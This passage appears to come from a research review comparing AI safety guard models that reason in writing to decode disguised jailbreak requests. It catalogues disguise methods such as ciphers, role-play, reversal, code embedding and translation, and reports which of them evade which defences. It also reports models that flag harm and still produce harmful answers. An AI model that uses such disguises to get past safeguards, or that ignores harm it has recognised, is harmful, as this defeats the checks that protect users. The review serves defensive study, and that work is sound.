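| Harmless prompt, harmful sentence in rationale | Harmful prompt, harmless sentence in rationale | Likely explanation |
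|---|---|---|
| unsafe | safe | The verdict depends on the written sentence |
| safe | unsafe | The guard read the cipher internally and the rationale was idle |
| unsafe | unsafe | The guard flags the cipher itself, or flags harm in either place |

Testing the guard on an unaltered harmless prompt in the same cipher would help separate the two explanations in the last row, since only a guard that flags the cipher itself should call that prompt unsafe. The altered sentence no longer matches the cipher, so the guard may react to the mismatch. Researchers should therefore also make a harmless change, such as replacing "bread" with "cake", and check that the verdict stays the same.

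### Giving the verdict more weight

A second comparison on a fixed base model suggests that the value of rationales depends on how training weights the parts of the target. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built a guard called ARBITER on Llama 3.1 8B. It writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then compares the two. The base model generated these rationales itself, without seeing the label. The researchers also trained guards with a simple rationale, in which the model just thinks the decision through, and guards with no rationale.

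Under the standard loss, a long rationale can outweigh the verdict. To avoid this, ARBITER averages the loss separately over each part of the target, then adds the averages with a weight of 1 for the label, 1 for the list of offending phrases and 0.1 for the rationale. Each guard was trained on one of three datasets and tested on the test sets of all three. The table gives the average F1 for detecting unsafe prompts over the nine combinations of training and test sets.

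| Training target | Standard loss | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 78.3 | not tested |
| Simple rationale | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both cases, then a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the standard loss, simple rationales lowered the score in all nine combinations, and two-sided ones lowered it in eight. With the new loss, ARBITER beat the guard without rationales in eight of the nine. But Islam and colleagues never trained a guard without rationales on the new loss. It might have improved such a guard too, because that guard's target also contained offending phrases and formatting, so the label was a small part of what it had to predict. ARBITER's lead of about 1.5 points could therefore come from the rationales, the loss or both.

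For a guard that unwraps requests, developers could give the recovered sentence its own high weight in the training target. A wrong word in the decoding would then increase the loss more than an unexpected word elsewhere in the rationale. But ARBITER's way of obtaining rationales would not work here, because a base model that can't read a cipher can't write a correct decoding of it. Its token limits (24 for each case and 40 for the comparison) would also be too short for decoding a sentence one letter at a time.

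ARBITER's verdicts did not always follow from its written reasoning. Two people read 200 of its outputs and found that the comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. The token limit may have cut off some comparisons before they reached a conclusion.

### Data and length

Sreedhar and colleagues found a small benefit from rationales. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data, average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.841 with rationales and 0.832 without. With Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 0.830 and 0.807. They averaged each score over four generations from the trained guard, so the scores don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

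Most of the Llama guard's gain on prompts comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793. Rationales made no visible difference on WildGuard's own test set, where F1 went from 0.885 to 0.882. That test set has many reworded prompts, which makes it the benchmark most relevant to disguised requests.

The study's main claim is that rationale guards need less data. A guard trained on 5,000 examples with rationales scored 0.842, as good as one trained on the full set of more than 80,000. Smaller random samples gave 0.828 with 2,500 examples, 0.780 with 1,000 and 0.746 with 500. Training for 50 passes instead of the usual five on a fixed set of 500 examples raised the score to 0.828.

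But they trained the label-only guard only on the full dataset, so they can't compare it with the rationale-trained guard at smaller sizes. Label-only training may not need much data either. Na's encoder scored 81.43 with a quarter of its corpus and 82.90 with all of it, though a quarter is still about 32,000 examples. For unwrapping, it would be worth training all four versions at several dataset sizes, because a developer who discovers a new disguise will have few examples of it.

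Longer rationales helped when the guard had to apply an unfamiliar policy. On CoSA, a benchmark in which the permitted content depends on the setting (a game may allow slurs, for instance), the guard with full rationales scored 0.882, the guard limited to one-sentence rationales 0.837, and the label-only guard 0.818. On ordinary benchmarks, one sentence was enough. An unfamiliar cipher is a different problem, but it also requires the guard to work through a rule it hasn't practised, so a short limit on the rationale is risky there too.

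The researchers' dual-mode guard, which can answer with or without a rationale, scored 0.847 without one, compared with 0.832 for the guard trained only on labels. Some of the benefit of training on rationales therefore seems to remain when the guard doesn't write them. It would also help to test an unwrapping guard with rationales switched off. If it still catches requests in new ciphers, then training has taught it to decode internally, and the operator doesn't need it to generate the extra text.

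### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Written reasoning has a serious disadvantage that average scores can hide. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's corpus and tested it with reasoning on and off. The table gives averages over nine safety test sets, in percent.

| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6 | 76.9 |
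| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0 | 62.6 |

Reasoning increased the guard's accuracy but made it much less useful to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern at the 1% false-alarm limit in all eight models they prompted, without fine-tuning, to classify prompts and responses.

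The cause is overconfidence. As a model reasons, the probability it assigns to a label tends to move towards 0 or 1, whether or not the label is correct. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after.

Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.99 to 90 of 100 harmful prompts and to 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only 10. Any threshold that catches the 90 harmful prompts also flags the 30 harmless ones, so the operator must set it above 0.99 and loses nearly all the recall. If only 8 harmless prompts had scored 0.99, recall would have been 90%. A guard can therefore be confident and still do well at a strict limit, as long as its confident false alarms stay within that limit.

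Reasoning improved recall at a low false-positive rate in a different task, judging whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. On questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. At its normal threshold, the reasoning version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers.

Na reports a similar gap on safety data. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 44.8% for the LeanGuard encoder and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The two guards differ in architecture, so the rationale may not explain the whole gap. Chegini and colleagues avoid that problem, but they seem to have compared two modes of one model, without training a second model on labels. Their result measures the effect of writing a rationale before each verdict, and is weak evidence on whether rationales are better or worse as training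 material.

An unwrapping guard could do well or badly at a strict limit. It should make few confident mistakes if it decodes harmless enciphered prompts correctly and judges them as accurately as plain ones, but if it invents a decoding, it may be just as confident in the resulting verdict.

Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning worked well for checking answers against sources. On the COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B's recall rose to 79.2%. Averaging the two may help less when the guard can decode a cipher only by writing it out, because the score without reasoning would carry little information. In that case, averaging scores over several separately written rationales might work better. If the decodings differ, some of the verdicts probably will too, which moves the average away from the extremes. But each extra rationale takes more compute.

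### Replacing the text with hidden states

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) introduced LR-GUARD, which, like RealGuard, replaces written reasoning with hidden states. It uses ARBITER as a teacher and adds 32 special tokens after the prompt. Eight stand for the case that the prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe and sixteen for the comparison. The hidden states at these tokens are trained to resemble the teacher's as it writes each part. A separate add-on can turn them back into text if someone wants to inspect a decision.

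LR-GUARD had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and was 19.4 times faster when processing one prompt at a time. The researchers also tested whether the hidden states affect the verdict, using a version of the swap described above in which they replaced the states with those from another prompt of similar length. States from a prompt with the same label raised the probability of the correct label on average, while those from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The hidden reasoning therefore influences the verdict, at least on ordinary prompts.

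Islam and colleagues tested LR-GUARD on ordinary moderation datasets, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts. They did not test it separately on encoded requests. LR-GUARD caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. They count this as a test on unfamiliar data because the guard had trained on WildGuard's dataset. But the same rewording tool produced the disguises in both datasets, so the types of disguise were not really new to the guard.

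There is also reason to doubt that this design would help with ciphers. LR-GUARD processes all 32 tokens in a single pass, so the tokens allow more parallel computation but add no layers for decoding a request and then judging it.

CoLaGuard, from Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, is closer to written reasoning in this respect because it feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input six times, adding six sequential passes. Its average F1 was 80.92 without these passes and 83.78 with all six, almost the same as GuardReasoner's 83.77. Part of this gain may simply be because the guard was trained with six passes and did worse without them. Sai and colleagues left multilingual prompts and adaptive attackers for future work, and did not test encodings separately.

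LR-GUARD's add-on would be a poor way to check an unwrapping, because it generates its text after the verdict and is meant to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. One annotator compared 100 of these reconstructions with the originals and judged that all three parts kept their meaning in 72. Even a close match may be useless for a decoded request, since "How do I break bread?" and "How do I bake bread?" differ by one word but mean different things.

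### The cost of written reasoning

The table shows the average time per prompt in several studies, where hidden reasoning counts as no written rationale.

| Comparison | Hardware | No written rationale | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues, one base model | eight A100 GPUs | 19 ms | 26 ms for one sentence, 51 ms in full |
| Islam and colleagues, label-only guard and ARBITER | one H100 GPU | 67 ms | 664 ms |
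| Islam and colleagues, LR-GUARD and ARBITER, one prompt at a time | one H100 GPU | 505 ms | 9,821 ms |
| Islam and colleagues, LR-GUARD and ARBITER, 50 prompts at a time | one H100 GPU | 61 ms | 664 ms |
| Sai and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner 8B | one H100 GPU | 111 ms | 4,408 ms |

Written reasoning took longer in every case, from about a third longer for one sentence to 40 times as long. Much of the difference depends on how many prompts the hardware handles at once. ARBITER's time per prompt fell by a factor of nearly 15 when it processed 50 prompts together. Batching probably also explains why GuardReasoner reports 36 milliseconds per prompt for the same 8B guard that took more than four seconds in Sai and colleagues' test. A service with heavy traffic can lower its average time per prompt by processing many at once, but each user still has to wait for the guard to finish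 writing.

Na estimates that a reasoning guard needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. For a rationale of *T* tokens, the estimate is

cost ratio ≈ (*T* + 1) × (size of reasoning guard / size of label-only guard).

With *T* around 100 and sizes of 1.24 billion and 395 million parameters, this gives a factor of roughly 300, which Na rounds to two orders of magnitude. The formula counts the computation for reprocessing the whole prompt each time the guard writes a token. Most software stores and reuses earlier results, so the real difference in computation should be smaller. This doesn't remove the delay, because the guard still has to generate tokens one at a time.

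Unwrapping a translated or split request might take only a few more tokens than writing a one-sentence rationale, but decoding a long cipher letter by letter could take several hundred.

An operator could save most of this time by having a fast guard choose which prompts the slower one checks, as OpenAI does. If the fast guard took as long as the label-only guard and the slow one as long as ARBITER, checking every prompt with the first and 5% of them with the second would take an average of 67 + 0.05 × 664, or about 100 milliseconds per prompt. The fast guard would only need to flag prompts that might be wrapped, not decode them. That is fairly easy with Base64 but much harder with a story, which may look like any other creative writing.

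## Tests on wrapping methods left out of training

Most studies that train a model to reason and then test it on unfamiliar disguises use chat models that learn to refuse, not separate guards. They are the closest evidence on wrapping methods left out of training, because the controlled guard comparisons had no separate test on encodings. The results generally favour reasoning. But "unseen" means different things in different studies, and most of them compare a reasoning model with other defences instead of with the same model trained only on refusals.

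### What chat models can show about guards

A chat model trained only to refuse resembles a label-only guard, because it is trained to answer nearly every harmful prompt with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Most of the chat models in these studies are also about the size of common guards. If reasoning helps a chat model refuse requests in a new disguise, it might also help a guard flag them.

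The benefit could be smaller for a guard, though. Writing out some reasoning before answering gives a chat model a chance to resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing. A guard only gives a verdict, so it faces less of this conflict.

These studies count harmful answers, so a chat model that misreads a request looks safe, whereas a guard that makes the same mistake may let the request through. They also don't score each prompt against a threshold, so they can't measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

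Researchers usually choose disguises that work well on undefended models, and a disguise works only if the model can read the request. The results therefore mostly concern requests that the model could already read but failed to refuse. They are weak evidence about ciphers that a small guard can't decode.

### Reasoning and refusals trained on the same requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, made the comparison closest to training on rationales versus training on labels. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. For the harmful requests, one copy of each model learned to give GPT-4o's refusals, and the other learned to write GPT-4o's reasoning and then refuse. Both copies had the same training settings, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines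 to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

The guidelines told GPT-4o to work in steps, try several approaches, rate the safety of its own reasoning from 0 to 1, and use those ratings to decide its final answer. Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the training prompts so the model would learn to reason this way without them.

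The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Llama Guard 3 classified each case using the plain request and the final answer.

| Test requests | 8B, refusals only | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Role-play | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
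| Historical framing | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive scenario | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Reasoning lowered attack success across the four disguises by an average of 45 points for the 8B model and 54 for the 70B. The harmful training requests were plain, so no test disguise shares parts with a training disguise. The whole gain comes from learning to reason about plain requests. Neither copy could have learned in training that a disguise is itself a sign of harm.

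The pretended cipher is misleading, however, because its prompt describes the conversation as being in cipher and includes examples, but there is nothing to decode. The zeros in that row are therefore evidence about role-play rather than encodings. The rationales were not designed for unwrapping either, although the published examples begin with a statement of the user's request.

The advantage held for three other base models. With the full training set, success on role-play requests fell from 66.5% to 19.0% for Gemma 2 9B, from 49.5% to 11.0% for Mistral 7B and from 54.0% to 4.5% for Qwen2 7B. But with only 800 harmful training requests, Gemma's reasoning copy answered more plain harmful requests (39.0%) than its refusal copy did (30.5%).

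The results also depend heavily on which model writes the rationales. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, the trained 8B model gave unsafe answers to 18% of plain requests and 64% of those with historical framing. Both rates are higher than the refusal copy's. A developer with a weak rationale writer might do better with labels.

Other kinds of training can also match or beat reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two that alter a model's internal activity without teaching it to reason, all applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct. On persuasive scenarios, attack success was 26% for the reasoning model and 4% and 2% for the other two. On historical framing, it was 6% for the reasoning model and 2% for both others. The methods used different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the results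 show that training on stock refusals is a weak baseline, and that beating it by 45 points doesn't mean rationales are necessary.

Wang and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves a model with safety knowledge that it fails to use. As evidence, they sampled up to 128 answers per prompt from the refusal-trained model and counted an attack as a failure if even one answer was safe. By this measure, the success rates of the role-play and pretended-cipher attacks fell below 10%. But the test is very lenient, because a model that gave a safe answer just 4% of the time, independently on each attempt, would produce at least one in 128 attempts with probability 1 − 0.96¹²⁸, or 99.5%. The model could give safe answers, but some of them may have had little to do with understanding the request.

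On plain questions that only sound dangerous, the reasoning version of Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 92%, close to the original model's 95%. None of the tests of harmless requests used disguised ones, so they did not measure whether the reasoning version would also answer a harmless question inside the same role-play.

### New disguises made from familiar parts

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to take disguises apart. Their method, Cognitive-Driven Defense, treats every disguise as a combination of a few basic manipulations. They examined 13 published techniques and listed 21 manipulations, including word replacement, translation, reversal, encoding, embedding text in code and setting a request in a fictional scene.

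The rationale first describes the task that the prompt as a whole appears to set. If the tone or structure seems odd, the model then examines the suspicious part, names the manipulations and infers the hidden purpose. For example, if a coding exercise contains the string "?loow hsaw I od woH", the rationale would describe the programming task, identify the string as reversed text and recover "How do I wash wool?"

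Pu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on at most 1,904 examples, then used reinforcement learning. An output earned one point for a correct answer and another if a second model judged its reasoning consistent and grounded in the prompt. They also gave a bonus for each manipulation outside the list of 21:

bonus = min(α × *H*, |*r*| / κ)

*H* is the model's average uncertainty over the tokens that name the manipulation. *r* is the output's score relative to other outputs for the same prompt, and α and κ are constants, with κ > 1. The bonus encourages the model to propose new explanations for unfamiliar prompts, and the limit keeps any one bonus smaller than the ordinary reward.

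However, the method adds the bonuses together, so several could outweigh the ordinary reward. If *r* is −1 and κ is 2, an output that names three new manipulations could gain 1.5 and end with a positive score. The consistency check should catch some invented manipulations, but no part of the reward compares the recovered request with the original text.

Pu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o rated the answer's harmfulness 5, the top score, so an answer with some prohibited content could score 4 and not count. Training had covered three of the kinds of disguise tested: rewriting by another model, nested fictional scenes, and code. Against Qwen2.5-7B without a defence, these succeeded 29.82%, 93.92% and 78.66% of the time. With the full method, the rates were 0%, 1.00% and 1.03%.

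The next table gives attack success rates for the four disguises that Pu and colleagues call unseen, in percent.

| Unseen disguise | No defence | Fine-tuning on reasoning | With ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 88.29 | 12.87 | 8.32 | 2.45 |
| Reordered text | 94.35 | 32.73 | 21.75 | 6.32 |
| Series of invented characters | 93.22 | 27.92 | 16.11 | 4.06 |
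| Structured queries | 91.12 | 24.88 | 13.45 | 3.87 |

After fine-tuning alone, the unseen disguises still succeeded 12.87% to 32.73% of the time, compared with 3.21% for nested scenes and 4.56% for code. Learning to imitate written reasoning therefore helped only partly with unseen disguises, and reinforcement learning produced much of the remaining improvement. This matches the string experiments, in which supervised training on written steps did little to improve results on new combinations.

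The figures in the last column come from the paper's main results for Qwen. In the paper's ablation, the row for the full method is labeled Qwen, but its figures are identical to the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement is similar in size with either set of figures, but the mistake makes it less certain that the two middle columns describe Qwen.

Pu and colleagues call the four disguises unseen because they date from 2025 and, in their view, fall outside the 21 manipulations. Yet all four closely resemble manipulations among the 21, which include reversal, embedding text in code or other data formats, and building fictional scenes. Of the three kinds of transfer, the test comes closest to measuring transfer to new combinations of known steps. It doesn't include a cipher whose rule was absent from the model's training.

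Pu and colleagues tested how much overlap between training and test techniques matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on manipulations from two or three of five techniques, then tested it on all five. Reinforcement learning lowered attack success on both the techniques used in training and those left out. Training on nested scenes and code protected the model especially well against the left-out techniques, much better than training on model-rewritten prompts and reordered text.

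Their explanation is that nested scenes and code both place a request inside another structure, as a function call does. Reordering a sentence has little in common with that. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and from only a few training mixes, but it is plausible. If it is right, training a guard on stories and code would help it with requests placed inside other structures but do little for ciphers.

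Pu and colleagues did not train a version on the same prompts with labels or refusals alone. Their closest comparison is with SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how a chat model chooses each token and adds no reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeDecoding held the four unseen disguises to between 8.39% and 11.23%. That is better than fine-tuning on reasoning chains achieved before reinforcement learning, and better than two other defences that train models to reason, R2D (18.15% to 38.01%) and STAIR (44.31% to 52.86%).

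The full method did not make the models refuse more harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of safe questions that look harmful, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 15.14% to 8.15%. But these questions are not disguised, and it is unclear from the paper whether any of the harmless training prompts were. The trained Qwen took 1.135 times as long per token, but this figure leaves out the time spent writing the extra tokens.

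### Generalising and being told about a new disguise

*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts a library of known disguises in the chat model's instructions, with a name, definition and example for each. The model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first identifies which disguise the prompt uses, then states the user's core intent, and finally applies a safety policy to that intent. During training, the researchers randomly removed irrelevant entries so that the model would learn to consult the library instead of memorising it.

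They made some of the training data by disguising harmful requests themselves, so they knew both the strategy and the plain request. For existing disguised prompts, they had a language model infer both. After fine-tuning, they sampled several versions of each reasoning step, had GPT-4o score them against these strategies and requests, and trained the model to prefer the best version to the worst. This avoids the main weakness of choosing preference pairs by verdict alone, because a step with an invented request scores badly even if the model then refuses.

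For harmless prompts, by contrast, the training target listed no strategy and repeated the original prompt as the intent. The target for a harmless "?loow hsaw I od woH" would not mention the reversal or include the decoded question, "How do I wash wool?" Every training example whose target names a disguise is therefore harmful, so the model can learn to refuse whenever it finds one.

This shortcut could partly explain why ARMOR was safe in every case where it recovered the intent correctly and usually stayed safe when it recovered the wrong intent. Zhao and colleagues credit the policy check with catching the errors, but a model that had learned to distrust any named disguise would show the same pattern. ARMOR answered 86.0% of plain harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 96.8% for the base model, but only disguised harmless questions could separate the two explanations.

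An ablation by Zhao and colleagues shows that naming the disguise helps. A version trained without this step complied with 5.2% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 0.3% for the full version. On a set of prompts rewritten by another model, the rates were 13.1% and 1.6%. Both versions stated the intent and reasoned about it, so the result supports starting a rationale with the name of the wrapping. It doesn't compare training on unwrapping with training on labels. WildJailbreak is also a poor test of generalisation here, because the training data included its disguised prompts.

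Four other disguises are called "unseen" because they were missing from the original library. Zhao and colleagues tested the model with no library, with the original one, and with one updated to describe the new disguises. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Disguise | No library | Original library | Updated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered text | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invented citations | 7.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
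| Indirect references | 13.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Code task | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only the first two columns measure generalisation, because in the third the operator has told the model what to look for. The paper's abstract presents a success rate of zero as generalisation to unseen strategies, but the model reached zero on all four only with the updated library. The update changed the rate by at most one point, so the result with the original library is nearly as good and more informative.

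A library without the right entry helped surprisingly much. The general steps for taking a prompt apart may carry over from one disguise to another. But the model always had a library during training, so removing it also made the input unfamiliar. The first column may therefore understate what the model had learned. Zhao and colleagues also give no rates for the undefended model on these four disguises. A disguise missing from the library could still have appeared among the many disguised prompts in the training data.

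They also tested the model against two automated methods that search for wordings it will answer. The attacks succeeded 4% and 8% of the time, compared with 96% and 98% for the base model. The search produced these prompts during the test, so they were new, though the model may have seen parts of them in training. The main comparison also includes the base model and models that reason in other ways, but no model trained on the same prompts with refusals alone.

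A shorter version, ARMOR-Think, cut the safety reasoning to about a third of its length. It complied with 0.1% of the WildJailbreak prompts and averaged 5% against the two search methods, versus 6% for the full-length version. This is encouraging for guards, because every extra token adds delay. However, none of these disguises seems to need long letter-by-letter decoding, so the result may not hold for disguises that do.

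Wang and colleagues' experiments separate the two effects more clearly because they include a refusal-trained model. On prompts that another language model had repeatedly rewritten, the refusal-trained 8B model failed 96% of the time and the reasoning model 68%. The researchers found that most failures involved invented roles or scenes, then added an instruction to stay alert to harm in virtual situations. The refusal-trained model still failed 96% of the time, while the reasoning model's rate fell to 14%.

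The drop from 96% to 68% shows generalisation, and the further drop to 14% shows that the reasoning model could use a hint. The ability to use hints may matter more to an operator, who could describe a new disguise in the guard's instructions on the day it appears. But this only works if someone has noticed the disguise. A broad warning of this kind could also make a guard flag harmless fiction, which the experiment did not measure.

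Knowledge of a test can influence the training data even when the data contain no disguised prompts. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggested that guidelines on historical context and user intent would help with the two hardest disguises. For the later version, they added such guidelines when generating the rationales but kept disguised prompts out of the training set. Attack success fell from 17% to 12% on historical framing and from 44% to 30% on persuasive scenarios.

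### Decoding a request and acting on it

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which announces a method for training reasoning models to apply written safety policies, includes an example with a real cipher. A user encodes a request for help avoiding the police by shifting each letter 13 places. The o1 model writes out the decoded sentence in its hidden reasoning, checks it against OpenAI's policy and refuses. An unwrapping guard would follow the same steps but end with a verdict instead of a refusal.

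The example shows that a model can do this, but it uses the shift that o1 was most likely to know already. A single chosen example also can't show how often the model succeeds.

The training focused more on teaching policies than on teaching decoding. OpenAI inserted the relevant policy text into prompts, had a reasoning model generate responses, filtered them, and removed the policy text before fine-tuning, so the model had to learn both the policies and how to reason about them. During the reinforcement learning stage that came next, a reward model with access to the policies scored the answers. o1's ability to undo a letter shift probably came from its general training.

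OpenAI reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but the announcement gives no figures for this and doesn't specify whether the data left out of training included encoded or non-English prompts. It mainly compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differ from o1 in much more than their safety training.

A small model that imitates this kind of reasoning may not become as safe as its teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some of the unsafe behaviour of their base models. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Many prompts that drew an unsafe answer on one attempt drew safe answers on most others, so the students could refuse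 but did so inconsistently.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained student's internal activity with that of its base model on the same text. The two models' activity was more alike for unsafe responses than for safe ones. They then sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the one for which the activity differed most. This cut attack success by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on school mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%. When the students had also been trained with reinforcement learning, the method still cut attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so that training had not removed their vulnerability to attacks.

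Choosing the response in which the student was most confident raised attack success by 46.2%, 75.5% and 87.2% on the three benchmarks. If guards behave similarly, a guard's confidence in its rationale would be a poor sign that it has unwrapped the request correctly. The benchmarks shared no prompts with the training set, but this is a weaker standard than leaving out a whole type of disguise. The study compares ways of choosing among a reasoning model's answers, so it doesn't measure reasoning against refusals or labels.

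Wang and colleagues found that a model can recognise harm and then ignore it. In an ablation with the small training set, they taught the model to reason in steps without rating its own safety. Attack success on role-play prompts was 30.0%, almost the same as the 31.5% for refusals alone. Adding self-assessment lowered it to 11.0%, but in some cases the model gave its own reasoning a safety score of zero and still produced the harmful answer. Requiring the final answer to refer back to the lowest score reduced the rate to 4.5%.

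A guard model's verdict can contradict the text it decoded, even though the guard doesn't answer the request. The ablation supports ending the rationale with a sentence that applies the policy to the decoded text. It also suggests that a study could find no benefit from reasoning simply because its rationales lacked that sentence.

### Unfamiliar attacks on a separate guard

*RSafe* trains a guard with reinforcement learning from the start, with no written rationales to imitate. The guard receives a list of safety policies, reasons about the text and gives a verdict. Training rewards it for following the required format and for getting the verdict right.

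The developers report better generalisation than existing training methods, both to new categories of harm and to unfamiliar jailbreak attacks. They describe the usual method as supervised fine-tuning on labelled prompts, which in most guards means training on labels alone. Outperforming such guards is evidence for the value of rationales only if the base model and training prompts are the same. Even then, the gain could come from reinforcement learning. The cleanest control would be a guard that receives the same reward for its verdict but writes no reasoning, tested in addition to the label-only guard.

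New categories and new disguises also test different abilities. *RSafe* lets an operator add a policy while the guard is in use, such as a copyright rule that was absent from training. The guard must then apply an unfamiliar rule to a readable request, but the operator has specified what to look for, as with ARMOR's updated library. A request in an unfamiliar cipher may fall under a rule covered in training, and the hard part is decoding it.

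The reward in *RSafe* doesn't distinguish between these abilities:

reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

The format and accuracy terms of the reward are each 0 or 1, and accuracy counts only if the format is correct. The reward does not depend on what request the rationale recovers, so good verdicts on unseen attacks would not show whether the guard had learned to unwrap them.

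## Evidence on translation, role-play and split requests

The tests on unfamiliar disguises provide little evidence about other languages or requests split across several messages. Studies of these disguises give mixed results. Translating a request before judging it helps mainly when the translation is good. Training a model to state the user's purpose seems to help against role-play, though most of the evidence comes from chat models. There is hardly any evidence on split requests.

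### Translating first or judging directly

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates foreign-language text into English and judges the translation rather than the original. The system identifies the language, sends anything not in English to a translation model that covers 132 languages, and passes the result to a guard with three billion parameters. The guard writes an assessment and then a verdict.

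Several existing models judged about 100,000 prompts and responses to produce X-Guard's training data. A text was labelled unsafe if at least two of these judges classified it that way, and the rationale came from a judge that agreed with the label. X-Guard was then fine-tuned on the rationales, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, correct policy categories and assessments of at least three sentences. In an earlier attempt with reinforcement learning alone, the small model did not learn to reason properly. X-Guard's rationale doesn't unwrap the request, because it assesses text that another model has already translated into English.

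The main test used 500 chat-model responses, translated into every language. The table shows accuracy in English and in the seven other languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
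| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |

X-Guard leads by almost five points in English but trails by an average of 1.5 points in the other seven languages. Its English score may be inflated, since the same panel of judges labelled both its training data and the test. Its accuracy across all 132 languages was 70.4%.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced X-Guard's low scores in several languages to translation failures. They had extended the translation model from about 50 languages to 132 with limited data, and its translations into English were much worse for the added languages. But a language with plenty of training text can also be a weak point. X-Guard did worse in French and Spanish, which were among the original languages, than in Hindi or Thai.

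X-Guard also has a rule for prompts that combine questions in several languages: it translates the questions one at a time. On 100 such prompts, half of them harmful, X-Guard judged 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 and the 50% expected from guessing. The developers wrote the rule for the format they tested, so the result is weak evidence about other ways of mixing languages.

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards to judge the original text directly. The guards output labels without a rationale, and the 8B version had the best prompt score on TRACE. Their 1.91 million training samples cover 17 languages and combine machine translations of WildGuard's data with real chatbot conversations. Speakers of the 16 non-English languages checked a sample of the translations. Their majority labels agreed closely with those for the English originals, so translation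 rarely changed whether a text was harmful.

The next table shows F1 on one set of prompts in English, in translation and in mixed-language form.

| Guard | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

Translation lowered the larger PolyGuard's score by about five points and the smaller one's by about twelve. Mixed-language prompts were easier than fully translated ones, probably because they still contained some English. But on a different set of prompts, mixing languages lowered the larger model's score from 94.1 to 88.6.

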